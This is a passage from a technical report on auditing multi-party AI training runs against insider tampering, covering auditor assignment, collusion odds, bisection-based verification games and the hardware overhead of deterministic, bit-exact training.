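They would have to trust one another's results, however. Srivastava and colleagues need only one honest auditor, but in their scheme every auditor repeats the whole run. If members divide the steps, each segment needs an honest auditor of its own. Suppose that two of the ten members secretly work with the insider. If a random draw assigns every segment to one member, there is a 20% chance that the tampered segment goes to one of those two. If the draw assigns every segment to two members, the chance that both are dishonest is

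$$\frac{2}{10} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 2\%.$$

With three members per segment, at least one must be honest, but the replay takes three times as long. The draw has to come after the cluster commits to the segment, because otherwise the insider could tamper with a segment that a friendly auditor was going to check.

A lazy member might skip the work and copy the cluster's published hash. To prevent this, the cluster could publish only the top hash of its tree and reveal a segment's final hash after the auditors have submitted theirs. It should also avoid giving a member two neighbouring segments, because the starting checkpoint of the later one is the correct answer for the earlier one. Members who trust nobody can still use some of their capacity to check segments they choose themselves.

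### Settling a disagreement

If a member reports a mismatch, the host may reply that the member made the mistake. Srivastava and colleagues handle this with a "verification game", a procedure from blockchain research that lets a judge with little computing power decide who is right. The game finds the first disputed step by binary search through the two sides' trees of state hashes. This takes 17 comparisons for OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, or seven if the dispute is about one segment of 100 steps. A trainer who refuses to reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit.

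The judge would still have to recompute a whole step. In the frontier run, this would keep one H100 busy for 29 days. Arun and colleagues therefore narrow the dispute to a single operation:

1. Each side saves a limited number of checkpoints during training, for example 20, and sends the judge their hashes. The judge finds the first checkpoint on which the two sides disagree.
2. Each side re-runs the stretch that led to this checkpoint and saves 20 new checkpoints along the way. They repeat this until only one step is left.
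3. For that step, each side lists all the operations in an agreed order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The state hash that each side has already sent is the top of a tree built from this list, so neither side can now change its list.
4. The judge finds the first operation on which the lists disagree. If both sides give the same inputs but different outputs, the judge recomputes the operation. If the inputs differ, the judge can trace them back to the data, the starting checkpoint or an earlier result that both sides accepted.

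With 20 checkpoints at each level, each side has to re-run

$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{20^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{19}$$

of the training, or about 5%. For the frontier run, that is about five days for the original cluster and 53 for a verifier with a tenth of the chips. With 100 checkpoints, it falls to one day and ten days, but both sides need more storage. For the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, Arun and colleagues estimate a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100.

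The judge needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model. In a large cluster, the disputed operation might be one chip's share of a matrix multiplication, which is small enough for even a slow emulator to run. A member with no AI chips could therefore use an ordinary computer to settle a dispute between two members with H100s, as long as it knew which kernel they had used.

Both procedures assume that honest machines produce identical bits. If they don't, the bisection search will end at the first harmless rounding difference. The search also saves work only for the judge. A verifier has to replay the altered step before it can dispute anything, so the search doesn't reduce the computation needed to find rare tampering.

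### Will a frontier project accept the overhead?

The overheads may well fall, because developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) proposes comparing large training runs bit for bit to find bugs, since differences in the loss are noisy and give little indication of the cause. The researchers work at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, which suggests that at least one large developer has a commercial interest in the technique.

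Early versions of such software can also usually be made faster. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the overhead of Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels from about 61.5% to 34%. *DASH* recovered some of the speed that deterministic attention loses, and Gensyn expects to eliminate most of OPEN-1B's hashing time. Exact sums can even save time for a project that would otherwise train deterministically in 16 bits, since CertiSum was up to 1.7 times as fast as that kind of training.

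But ordinary software is getting faster too, and an exact-replay method that can't use the same improvements falls further behind. Gensyn's library had a moderate overhead in 32-bit arithmetic but was 12 times slower than PyTorch in 16-bit, probably because PyTorch could fully use the chips' matrix units. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that training in 8 or 4 bits is 1.32 to 1.59 times as fast as training in 16. Engineers who change their number format for a gain of that size are unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown.

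Because of the overhead and their limited resources, OPEN-1B's developers trained it on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

For a frontier project, even a small percentage overhead requires a lot of extra hardware. To finish the example run in the same 100 days, the partners would need about 580 more H100s with an overhead of 2%, and between 3,400 and 17,500 more with CertiSum's overhead. With OPEN-1B's overhead, they would need at least 120,000 more, which is four times the size of the original cluster.

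Developers already seem willing to accept a few percent of overhead. A joint project might tolerate more than a single company would, because some members may refuse to take part in a run they can't check. An overhead of 12% would probably be negotiable and 60% much harder to agree on, especially if members feared that a competitor outside the project would overtake them. A fivefold slowdown looks unacceptable for anything but a small model.

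The partners couldn't avoid this overhead by using the exact software for only part of the run. LLM-42, a system for answering users' questions, makes only selected requests deterministic, so its overhead depends on how many requests need it. But in a training run, an insider would tamper with the steps that the exact software didn't cover.
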